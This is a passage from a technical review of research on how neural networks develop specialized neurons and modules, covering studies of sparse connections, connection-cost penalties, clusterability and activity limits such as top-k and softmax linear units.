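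Chance can matter in the same way for single neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 rare features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. The networks had 1,024 neurons, enough for every feature to have its own. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron to themselves.

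The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them silent unless their input was strong. Jermyn and colleagues found that starting all the biases near −1 reliably produced highly monosemantic networks without increasing the loss. A penalty on absolute activity could produce about as many monosemantic neurons, but it needed careful tuning because a strong penalty hurt accuracy and a weak one left more neurons polysemantic.

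The networks that started with negative biases were more specialized. They had slightly higher loss than the more polysemantic networks with 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower loss with more than 512. This fits the idea that polysemantic neurons help when a network has too few neurons, but it also shows that they can persist when the network has enough.

Neurons became *more* polysemantic when features were more common, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found. This is probably because the network had plenty of neurons and the compressed input was the bottleneck. Once about 64 features were present at a time, the network could no longer recover them precisely from its 64 input numbers. The change was gradual, with almost no monosemantic neurons left at about 128 features.

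Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that an activity penalty can even help create polysemantic neurons. At the start of training, random weights tie each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. The penalty favors concentrating a feature in few neurons, so training strengthens its largest connection and removes the rest. If two features start with the same strongest neuron, that neuron can end up representing both. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs should start this way. They called the result incidental polysemanticity, and found that noise in the neurons' activity can also cause it.

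This helps explain why activity penalties have mixed effects. A penalty can reduce how many neurons represent each feature without reducing how many features each neuron represents, especially if those features rarely occur together.

Sparse connections have also had mixed effects. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for wide layers by fixing a random subset of connections in advance, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better with the same compute.

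Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success with a different task, in which a network had to report whether all four inputs in at least one of eight groups were true. A dense network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. The researchers then split each neuron into two, divided its input connections between them, and continued training with the same total number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random and to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together. The weights for different groups also overlapped less.

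Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Each group in Kong and colleagues' task depends on only four inputs, so a neuron can lose most of its connections and still detect the group. In Jermyn and colleagues' task, information about each feature is spread across all 64 inputs, so removing any connection discards some of it. Kong and colleagues also doubled the number of neurons, so their result doesn't show that sparse connections would reduce overlap in a network of the same size.

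## Experiments with two modules joined by few connections

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used their two-digit networks to test how few connections there must be between modules for each to specialize. They studied the question again in 2025 with smaller modules and many more variations of the design. In both studies, modules that each saw one digit specialized strongly only when extremely few connections joined them.

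### A task that needs one shared bit

Both modules are recurrent networks, in which neurons send activity to one another over several time steps. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules exists, with the same number in each direction. In the main experiments, each module sees an image of one handwritten digit and has its own readout, a layer that scores the ten possible answers. The network chooses the answer with the highest score from either module.

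The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needs very little information about the other module's digit. If the left digit is 3 and the right digit is 8, the left module needs only the information that the right digit is even. To divide the work, each module could identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit, odd or even. The modules could also exchange much more, since the task doesn't discourage it.

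In the 2021 version, the connections between modules could change position during training. Whenever a connection weakened to zero, the algorithm replaced it with another at a random position, so the total stayed the same. This greatly improved the performance of very sparse networks.

Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity by *Q*, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share that random wiring would put there. With *n* neurons per module, 2*n*² connections lie inside the modules and 2*pn*² run between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*). Random wiring would put half of the connections inside. The difference is

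*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* is 0 when every possible connection exists, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear.

| Fraction *p* | *Q* | Connections each way, 100 neurons per module | Connections each way, 25 neurons per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 625 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 1,100 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 16 | 1 |

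Near its maximum, *Q* changes little even when the number of connections between the modules changes greatly. For modules of 100 neurons, cutting these connections from 100 to one raises *Q* only from 0.490 to 0.4999.

### How they measured specialization

The 2021 version used three measures. For the retraining measure, Béna and Goodman put a bottleneck of five neurons between each module and its readout. After training the network, they froze everything else and retrained the readout to identify one particular digit from those five neurons. The bottleneck was necessary because without it, a retrained readout could identify a module's own digit very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random.

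For the mask measure, Béna and Goodman kept all the trained weights fixed and searched for the 5% that worked best for identifying one digit. They then counted how many of those weights lay in each module. They chose 5% so that, in the sparsest networks, all the weights selected for a digit lay in the module that received it.

The correlation measure tested selectivity, using the average correlation between a module's activity on two inputs that shared one digit.

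Each measure gave a module one value for its own digit and one for the other digit. The specialization score was the difference between the two values divided by their sum. For example, accuracies of 90% and 30% give 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. This formula doesn't subtract chance performance, so under the retraining measure, perfect accuracy on a module's own digit and chance accuracy on the other digit give a score of only about 0.8.

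Béna and Goodman fixed this in the final version by rescaling each value *M* to (*M* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the value expected when a module and a digit are unrelated. For accuracy, *b* is 0.1, and for correlation it is the average across all pairs of inputs. They then subtracted each module's rescaled value for one digit from its value for the other, and took half the gap between the two modules' differences as the network's score. If the left module's difference is 0.92 and the right module's is −0.80, the network scores 0.86. If one module reads both digits and the other reads neither, the network scores 0.

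The final version kept the correlation measure but replaced the other two with probing and ablation. For ablation, Béna and Goodman trained a new readout on both modules to name a digit, then silenced one module. The result therefore shows how much information about the digit was lost, not how much worse the network became at its original task.

### How few connections it takes

In the 2021 networks, which had 100 neurons per module, the retraining and correlation measures began to rise only when *p* fell below about 0.01. The mask measure rose more gradually, but didn't increase substantially until *p* was below about 0.11. A network with *Q* = 0.35, which most people would call quite modular, has nearly 1,800 connections in each direction between its modules and could show almost no specialization.

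At *p* = 0.01 there are still 100 connections in each direction, although the task needs only one bit, whether a digit is odd. Each connection passes on a number at every time step, so together they can carry far more than that. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the threshold might have been so extreme because the task requires so little communication. They suggest varying how much information the modules need to share, to see whether the threshold moves.

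The final version used 25 neurons per module and showed the same pattern. Specialization was weak even above *Q* = 0.4, where fewer than 70 connections run each way, and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum *Q*. The rise is this sharp partly because the top fifth of *Q*'s range covers everything from 69 connections each way down to one.

Sparsity greatly reduced the accuracy of these small networks. Béna and Goodman report an accuracy of about 60% for the sparsest ones, rising with the number of connections. A network that identified both digits perfectly but chose at random which one to report would be right about 55% of the time, since either choice is correct when the digits are equal. The most specialized networks were therefore not much better than two good digit classifiers with no communication between them. The loss of accuracy probably depends on module size, because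 the 2021 networks had modules four times as large, and Béna and Goodman describe their accuracy as good at every level of sparsity.

It is also questionable whether scarce connections *cause* the specialization here. A module that sees only one digit and has almost no connections to the other module can't represent the other digit, however it is trained. Even a module with random recurrent weights would probably look specialized under the probing measure, since the 2021 experiments found that such modules preserve plenty of information about their own digit. The wiring separates the modules' roles from the start, and the experiment mainly shows how few connections are enough to undo that separation.

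### When both modules see both digits

In a better test, both modules receive both digits, so the inputs no longer determine which module processes which digit. Béna and Goodman trained networks of this type with a shared readout and varied the number of neurons per module, the number of connections between modules and the correlation between the digits.

Specialization was much weaker in these networks but still appeared when the modules were small. The most important factor was now module size rather than the number of connections, which had mattered most when each module received one digit. Béna and Goodman attribute this to modules becoming too small to process both digits.

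This result is the study's best evidence that a shortage of resources can make modules specialize, although the scarce resource is neurons, not connections. It is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' toy models, in which a shortage of neurons made features overlap. Those features were rarely present together, whereas the two digits always are.

Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were equal and found that modules stopped specializing when one digit was a good predictor of the other. This resembles the theoretical result that missing combinations of factors can favour mixed neurons. However, part of the effect could come from the measure. Suppose the digits are equal 60% of the time and a module identifies only the left one. A probe trained on the same data could be correct about the right digit 60% of the time by guessing that it is the same. After rescaling, that accuracy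 becomes 0.56, so the module scores 0.44 for specialization instead of 1.

By contrast, the two modules specialized more when they received letters from separate sets instead of digits from the same set. Learning to read one set of letters helps less with reading the other, so having one module handle both is less useful.

Networks whose modules each received one digit specialized more with a shared readout than with two separate ones. With separate readouts, one module often came to make most of the decisions, especially in networks with more connections. That module needed information about both digits to answer correctly, so it counted as unspecialized. The training method may encourage this pattern, because the error signal reaches the deciding module directly but the other only through the sparse connections.

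Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and advising could count as separate specialties. Their score measures only division by digit, so it would not detect this one. They also found that adding a five-neuron bottleneck before the readout increased specialization, perhaps because the final layer could then do less of the computation.

### Specialization that changes from moment to moment

The score also depends on when one measures it. Béna and Goodman probed the modules at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout. When the images stayed the same throughout, modules with many connections between them lost much of their specialization as soon as they began to communicate. The score then stayed level, presumably because the modules had little new information left to exchange.

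They then added noise that changed at each step, so every step brought new information about the digits. In densely connected networks, specialization now kept falling after the first drop, especially when the noise was strong.

In a third experiment, the two digits appeared at different times. When only the left digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it, the right module because it had no other digit to process. Once both digits were visible, each module began to specialize in its own digit, and then specialization declined again. These shifts were faster in networks with more connections. The digit a module specializes in can therefore change within a single run while its weights stay the same.

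Signals from other modules can also change how a module processes the same input. In *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026) trained recurrent networks to compare two stimuli under changing instructions. In networks with a lower and a higher area, feedback from the higher area helped the lower area process identical stimuli differently depending on the instruction. A probe that averages over instructions could miss this kind of specialization.

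### What else changes with the number of connections

Béna and Goodman's main comparison varies the number of connections between modules, which changes both how much information the modules can exchange and how many parameters the network has. In the 2021 networks, going from almost no connections between modules to all of them doubles the recurrent weights from 20,000 to 40,000. The total number of weights grows by only about 11%, because another 156,800 weights connect the two images to the modules.

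The timing experiments suggest that the channel matters more than the number of parameters, at least when each module sees one digit. Within a single run, specialization fell as soon as communication began, although the number of parameters stayed the same. A cleaner comparison would give the sparser networks extra connections inside their modules, so that every network had the same total. This would especially help explain the accuracy results, since extra parameters and extra communication could each improve accuracy.

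The networks are also very small and have only two modules, whose boundaries Béna and Goodman fixed before training. They note that their measures would miss any specialized groups of neurons that cross those boundaries.

### Why even disconnected modules can fail to specialize

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simple setting, modules can fail to specialize even with no connections between them. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer on a family of artificial datasets. One dataset has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The input gives an object's three features and an identifier unique to that object. The output has a part that depends on the features and a part that is unique to each object.

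A network can compute the feature-based outputs from the features, the identifiers or a mixture of both, and all three fit the full dataset equally well. But only the features help with new objects. Because there are only three features, a network using them can learn the rule from three suitably different examples. Three randomly chosen objects are different enough 57% of the time, and four are different enough 91% of the time. Learning from the identifiers requires all eight objects. Jarvis and colleagues therefore count a module as specialized only if it computes the feature-based outputs from the features alone.

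To find out when this happens, they derived the entire course of training. A linear network that starts with small random weights learns a set of independent patterns, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The strength *s* of a pattern at time *t* is

*s*(*t*) = *s*\* / (1 − (1 − *s*\*/*s*₀) e^(−2*λt*/*τ*))

Here *s*₀ is the pattern's small initial strength and *s*\* is its final strength. The value *λ* measures how strongly the input and output vary together along the pattern, and *τ* sets the speed of training. The network learns a pattern sooner when *λ* is larger.

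An object's identifier also reveals its features, such as its colour, so the input direction for colour includes the identifiers as well as the colour feature. With three features and one identifier per object, all of equal size, the colour feature contributes 8/9 of the signal and the identifier contributes 1/9. Training strengthens both contributions together, so no amount of training separates them. Jarvis and colleagues proved that a dense network never specializes on any dataset in the family.

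Jarvis and colleagues then gave the two kinds of output to separate modules, with no connections between them. The modules still didn't specialize, because the one for the feature-based outputs still received the identifiers. In the example, it would take a ninth of its signal from them. The modules specialized only when the researchers separated the inputs as well as the outputs. If the researchers left even some of the object-specific outputs with the feature-based module, it behaved like the dense network again.

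Specialization therefore depends on each module's inputs and required outputs as well as on the connections between modules. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, for example, modules specialized much less when each received both digits.

Jarvis and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs in a nonlinear image network. They placed three handwritten digits side by side to make a number from 0 to 999, and the network had to name each digit and classify the whole number into one of 1,000 categories. In an ordinary network, errors on the separate digits could not disappear until the network had learned the 1,000 categories fairly well, and performance on new images suffered. They also trained a network with two parallel halves, one for each task, and gave each half half as many image filters. The half that named separate digits reached nearly zero error on both training and test images.

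In this case, separating the outputs was enough, even though both halves received the whole image. Unlike the artificial datasets, the images had no ready-made identifier for the first half to use.

The theorem assumes enough hidden neurons to learn the whole task and no penalty for using them. It shows that ordinary training does not produce specialization by itself in these networks, but it does not establish whether a shortage of neurons or connections would. Jarvis and colleagues suggest studying sparsity in future work.

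### Recurrent networks with several areas

Some of the closest evidence on sparse connections comes from models of the brain. In *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks with three areas in a chain on a task from an experiment with monkeys. A network had to determine whether a checkerboard was mostly red or green, then select the target of the same colour, which could be on the left or the right. Once it had selected a direction, the colour no longer mattered for the task.

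The main networks had about 10% of the possible forward connections between areas and about 5% of the possible backward ones. A decoder could read the colour with 93% accuracy from the first area but only 51% from the last, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could read the chosen direction from the last area with 99% accuracy. The last area had specialized in the one variable that the answer required, while the first area represented several.

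Kleinman and colleagues then removed forward connections. In networks without biological constraints, this reduced the colour information in the last area but did not eliminate it. The effect was stronger in networks where, as in the brain, each neuron could either excite its targets or inhibit them, but not both. In these networks, colour information fell to chance when no more than 2% to 5% of the possible forward connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons existed. With none of these connections, it stayed very low even when the number of connections between excitatory neurons varied, which suggests that the type of connection that is scarce can matter as much as the number of connections.

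After training, the sparse connections carried the direction signal especially well and colour about as well as a random signal, so colour faded from one area to the next without having to be blocked. This supports the idea that a narrow channel favours the information a task needs. But the areas formed a chain in which only the last one produced the answer, and discarding information along such a chain is easier than dividing two tasks between equal modules.

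A network can also specialize without losing any connections. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, the researchers split a fully connected recurrent network into two groups of neurons and penalized mutual information, a measure of how much the activity of one group reveals about the other's. The network had to remember two independent bits. The groups' specialization, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it, over 20 runs each. Errors were similar in both cases.

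The average *Q* of the penalized networks, calculated from the sizes of their weights, was only 0.11, so they did not need strongly modular wiring to specialize. In Béna and Goodman's networks, even fairly modular wiring was not sufficient for specialization. The penalty directly limited shared information, which sparse connections limit only indirectly.

But the penalty also had an unintended solution. In half the runs, the network did not develop clearly modular wiring. In one of these runs, a single group handled both bits while the other produced mostly noise. Two groups share little information if one of them does nothing useful, so limiting communication does not guarantee that both will do useful work.

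Two studies from 2026 found a similar takeover, but their results conflict on when it occurs. *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* used a network with two memory banks and two types of data. With excitatory links between the banks, one bank took over both types. With inhibitory links or no links, each bank handled one type. The network with the takeover had the lower task loss, which suggests that specialization hurt performance.

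*A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) reports that inhibitory links alone did not produce specialization in a related network. After 30 passes through the training data, the network's scores were the same whether it had inhibitory links, excitatory links or no memory banks. The paper's explanation is that the network did not use the links because it had no signal to distinguish one side from the other. Like Jarvis and colleagues' result, this suggests that two identical modules may need to start with some difference in their inputs before restricting their communication can make them specialize.

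All these experiments begin with groups or areas that the researchers chose. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) criticizes multi-region models in general for this, because researchers can't study how regions come to interact if they fix a small set of regions and their circuit in advance. To test whether sparse connections can create modules, researchers have to let training determine where the connections go.

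## Experiments that charge for connections and let modules form

Training can determine where the connections go if every connection adds a penalty to the loss. A connection then remains only if it reduces the loss from errors by more than the penalty it adds. The idea comes from neuroscience. Connections in the brain take up space, use energy and delay signals, and longer ones do more of all three.

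Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, used this idea to explore how a brain could become modular as it develops, since there was some doubt that newborns' brain regions are already specialized. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), apparently describing this study in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, say that a cost on connection length made the networks more modular, but that this did not happen with other learning algorithms.

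### Evolving networks under a connection cost

Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of ordinary training. The program copied networks with random mutations and tended to copy fitter networks more often. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to output whether both the left half and the right half contained a target pattern. A network can solve this task by classifying each half separately and then combining the two results.

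In one set of 50 runs, only correct answers counted towards fitness. In the other set, fitness also depended on connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. An algorithm then searched each network for the division into modules with the highest *Q*. These were the results after 25,000 generations:

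| | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solved each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections were therefore more modular and more accurate. They also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues took networks that did the original task perfectly and changed the task to reporting a pattern in *either* half, those evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

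Clune and colleagues suggest that penalizing connections improved accuracy by leaving fewer of them to optimize. Perfectly accurate networks existed at many levels of modularity, but without the penalty, evolution often got stuck on less accurate networks that would have incurred large penalties. The penalty might not improve accuracy in ordinary training, which handles large numbers of weights much better than random mutation does.

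Most of these measurements concern wiring. Even the 56% figure, which Clune and colleagues call functional modularity, shows only that the left and right inputs fell into different parts of the wiring diagram. The 39% figure is better evidence of specialization because it counts runs in which one neuron's output gave the correct answer for the left half and another's did so for the right. However, these tests did not include removing a module to see which half of the task failed.

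Modular wiring is poor evidence here that the modules do different jobs, because the connection cost also raised *Q* on a task with no natural division. In that task, the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. *Q* rose less than it did on the task with two halves.

Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. When the researchers kept the length penalty but placed the inputs at random positions, the median *Q* was still 0.35 and the median network still performed perfectly, so the separation did not depend on the left and right pixels being far apart.

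Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and *Q*. Among networks that performed perfectly, lower cost went with higher modularity only when the total cost was below about 125. Above that level, cost could fall without modularity rising. This suggests a threshold for wiring, but they did not test whether functional specialization had one too.

A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also caused the modules in evolved networks to form a hierarchy. Without the cost, no hierarchy formed, even when the task was hierarchical.

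### Recurrent networks with positions in space

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, brought a cost on length to networks with ordinary training. They gave each neuron a fixed position in three-dimensional space and minimized

loss = task error + *γ* Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| *d*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

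where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons *i* and *j*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The extra ingredient is *C*ᵢⱼ, called communicability, which measures how easily signals can travel between the two neurons by all routes, direct and indirect. A connection is therefore most expensive when it is long and joins neurons that the network already links well.

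Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, compared this loss with a plain sparsity penalty, the sum of |*w*ᵢⱼ|. They used 100 neurons in a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. The network had to remember a goal location and then choose the closer of two options to it. Every neuron received the input and contributed to the output, so no group of neurons had a preassigned role.

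*Q* rose during training under both penalties, but rose further with the spatial one. The same happened when spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, learned to recognize spoken digits. Some modularity therefore appeared without any penalty on length, but the distance and communicability terms together increased it. Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks with each term alone, but their main comparison does not separate the two effects.

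They then measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. In the spatial networks, higher modularity went with lower entropy, whereas modular networks with the plain penalty had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that a plain penalty allows many kinds of modular wiring, while the spatial penalty allows only a narrow range. In one example, longer connections tended to be weaker, though this relationship was looser at the end of training than halfway through.

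None of this shows that the modules did different jobs. According to Sheeran and colleagues, Achterberg and colleagues had found mixed selectivity in the original networks, in which single neurons respond to several task variables. The networks therefore had modular wiring but also had neurons that were not specialized. Whole groups of neurons could still have specialized, but showing this would require probing or ablating them.

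The wiring seems to change gradually as a distance penalty gets stronger. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity kept rising as this penalty became stronger, while in networks whose penalty didn't depend on distance, modularity peaked at a weaker penalty. The networks that Sheeran and colleagues present all reached more than 90% accuracy on the choice task, so their results don't show how much a stronger penalty would reduce performance.

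### Swapping neurons to shorten their connections

A network can also get stuck with long connections. Suppose a neuron on the left side of a layer connects mainly to neurons on the right. Moving its role to the right would mean weakening all its weights while another neuron learned the same role, which could raise the error. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) solved this by letting neurons swap positions.

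Brain-inspired modular training arranges the neurons of each layer along a line or in a plane. Its penalty is the sum of |*w*| × *d* over all connections, where *w* is a connection's weight and *d* is its length, plus a small term for biases. The length has a fixed part for the gap between layers and a part that grows with sideways distance. If the sideways part is zero, the method becomes a plain sparsity penalty. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm swaps each of the neurons with the largest total weights with whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the penalty most. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, so the network's outputs stay the same.

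Liu and colleagues compared the parts of their method on a small task with two outputs, *x*₁*x*₄ + *x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₄ − *x*₂*x*₃. The plain penalty produced a sparse network with no visible modules. Adding either the length penalty or swapping made the network diagram easier to read, and adding both produced two clear parallel modules. The full method had a slightly higher error than training with no penalty, but a lower error than training with the plain penalty.

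Part of this improvement is only in how the network is drawn. A plain sparsity penalty ignores position, so swapping neurons under it changes the diagram but not what the network computes. A network that looks tangled could therefore be just as modular as one that looks tidy. However, networks trained with the length penalty could lose more of their weights before their error rose, so the penalty also changed the networks themselves.

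On other tasks, the network's structure matched the problem's. When one output depended only on *x*₂ and *x*₄ and the other only on *x*₁ and *x*₃, the network split into two separate modules. When three outputs all used some of the same squared inputs, it computed each square once and shared the result, which kept the connection penalty lower than separate modules would have. The split in the first case fits Jarvis and colleagues' theorem about linear networks, in which modules specialized only when both their inputs and their outputs were separate.

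Besides examining the wiring, Liu and colleagues checked what particular neurons represented and ablated modules. The ablations show that visible modules can be hard to interpret. A network that learned addition modulo 59 (addition that starts again from zero at 59) formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. All three modules contributed to the same answer, which Liu and colleagues compare to majority voting. But a simple majority vote among three accurate modules should still give the right answer after one is removed, so each module probably supplied partial evidence that the others lacked. In either case, the test did not show that the modules handled different subtasks.

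The penalty had little effect on classification accuracy, which stayed at 100% on three simple tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. On tasks that required numerical predictions, the error grew by a factor of 1.3 to 11, although on most of them it was very small without the penalty. Liu and colleagues changed the penalty's strength during training but did not systematically compare final networks at different strengths, so these experiments can't show whether specialization has a threshold. They also describe the tasks as toy problems and leave open whether the method works for large language models. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the length penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules that form.

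### Separate clusters without separate tasks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct penalty on larger networks in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They chose the clusters of neurons in advance and penalized the weights between them. Training determined how much weight remained between clusters, whereas Béna and Goodman fixed the number of connections between modules.

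Clusterability, *C*, is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies within clusters. Training minimized the ordinary error minus *λC*. With four equal clusters, random weights give a *C* of about 0.25. Pythia-70m, a small language model, started at 0.24 and reached 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. With eight clusters, *C* rose from 0.12 to 0.95.

The low starting values are somewhat surprising, because *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) found that trained networks are often more clustered than random ones. But a network can be more clustered than a random one and still be only weakly clustered. When Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to find the two best clusters in an ordinary image network, *C* was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

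To test what each cluster did, they switched off one cluster at a time, and also switched off every cluster except one. In an image network trained with the penalty, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. But clusters also specialized in particular classes in a network trained without the penalty. In Gemma, a larger language model that they trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized in any category of question, with or without the penalty.

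The results for GPT-2, another language model, are unclear because Golechha and colleagues interpret them in two opposite ways. In the main text, they write that for most examples, only one or two clusters of the penalized model could solve the example alone, while three or four clusters of the ordinary model often could. In the appendix, they write that several clusters of the penalized model could often solve an example alone.

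They conclude that the penalty did not increase specialization overall, but it did make circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of a network left after removing every connection that a given task doesn't need. On an image task, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than those of the network trained with the penalty. A cluster can therefore be easier to study without having a distinct function.

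One possible reason is that the clusters were less separate than a *C* of 0.97 suggests. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. If these hold about 3% of the squared weight, a typical one is still about a ninth as strong as a typical connection within a cluster. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, modules specialized strongly only when about 1% or fewer of the possible connections between them remained. The penalty also did not cover the language models' attention layers, which could carry information between clusters. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail.

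The penalty's effect on accuracy is also uncertain. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not decrease, and a small transformer solved modular addition completely even with fully separate clusters. But they also report that Gemma performed worse with the penalty. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) use the penalty as a baseline for a later method in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, and say that it reduces accuracy and fails to produce specialized modules.

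### Finding the specialized parts after training

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) measured the function of individual weights, so they did not have to choose clusters. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons each. It took two numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) at the same time, with a separate group of output neurons for each result. The loss included a plain sparsity penalty on the weights and no penalty for distance.

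After training, they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much each of the five answers changed. For each calculation, they then kept the quarter of each layer's weights that most affected its answer and set the rest to zero. The remaining subnetwork could usually still do that calculation but did worse on the others.

This test exaggerates specialization because the researchers also selected among the weights leading to the output neurons. A weight that leads only to the output for *ab* can't affect the answer for *a*², so selecting weights for *a*² tends to remove the output for *ab* even if the hidden layers are completely shared.

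A better measure is their score for how strongly the importance of each hidden-layer weight is concentrated on one calculation. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 with no penalty, 0.48 at a strength of 1, 0.88 at 5 and 0.87 at 10, over 30 runs each. Specialization rose with the penalty and then levelled off. Even the weakest penalty had a clear effect, so there was no sign that specialization required extreme sparsity, whereas in Béna and Goodman's networks it did. The comparison is loose because penalty strength is not a count of connections, and four strengths are too few to rule out a sharp rise between two of them.

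The first and last hidden layers had almost the same score without a penalty, but when a penalty was added, the weights in the first layer stayed less specialized than those in the last. All five calculations use the same two numbers, so early processing can be useful to several of them, while later layers are closer to the separate outputs. A small transformer trained on the same calculations also contained subnetworks that contributed more to some calculations than to others.

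Shi, Ouyang and Qian found that a penalty on squared weights produced less specialization in the later layers than one on absolute weights, probably because it shrinks weights without removing them. Whittington and colleagues had found squared penalties more effective in their linear networks, but they tested whether each neuron followed one factor of the input. Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested whether each weight served one of several outputs. Removing weights can separate the paths to different outputs even if the neurons along those paths still respond to a mixture of inputs.

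## Trained networks in which few neurons are active at once

A limit on activity constrains neurons rather than their connections. If only a few neurons can be active on each input, each might have to represent something specific. Whittington and colleagues showed that sparse activity alone doesn't separate factors that are always present. But most features of text and photographs are absent most of the time, so a limit on activity might separate them better.

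### Four ways to limit activity

ReLU limits activity the least, because it sets no target for how many neurons should output zero. A neuron whose input is negative as often as it is positive will output zero half the time.

Whittington and colleagues tested ReLU's effect on image networks, using computer-generated scenes that vary in six factors. The networks compressed each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilt the image from it. A standard score, the mutual information gap, is high when each factor has its own neuron. Adding ReLU to the compressed layer of a common type of network raised this score, and the best networks had both high scores and accurate reconstructions. Whittington and colleagues attribute the effect to ReLU preventing negative activity, rather than to the inactive neurons that result.

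A penalty on absolute activity is also called an L1 penalty. Lowering an activation from 0.1 to 0 reduces this penalty as much as lowering one from 5 to 4.9, so it keeps pushing weak activations down until they reach zero. A penalty on squares would fall by 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so it leaves many activations weak but not zero. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues and of Lecomte and colleagues, L1 penalties could produce either monosemantic or polysemantic neurons, and strong ones reduced accuracy.

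A top-*k* limit keeps the *k* strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, activations of 5, 0.2, −3 and 0.1 become 5, 0, −3 and 0. Unlike the L1 penalty, the limit fixes the number of active neurons exactly and doesn't shrink the activations it keeps. A neuron that is never among the *k* strongest receives no error signal during training, so it can't learn.

When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in the experts of an already trained model, the loss rose by 2.9%. This shows that the model relies little on its weak activations, but it can't show what causes specialization.

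### Softmax linear units

The remaining device makes neurons compete during training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested it in language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. They changed the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons and process each token separately. The usual activation function there, GeLU, is close to *x* × sigmoid(1.7*x*), so a neuron's activity depends only on its own input *x*. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes it depend on the whole layer:

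SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ)

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so neurons with large inputs suppress those with small ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0.

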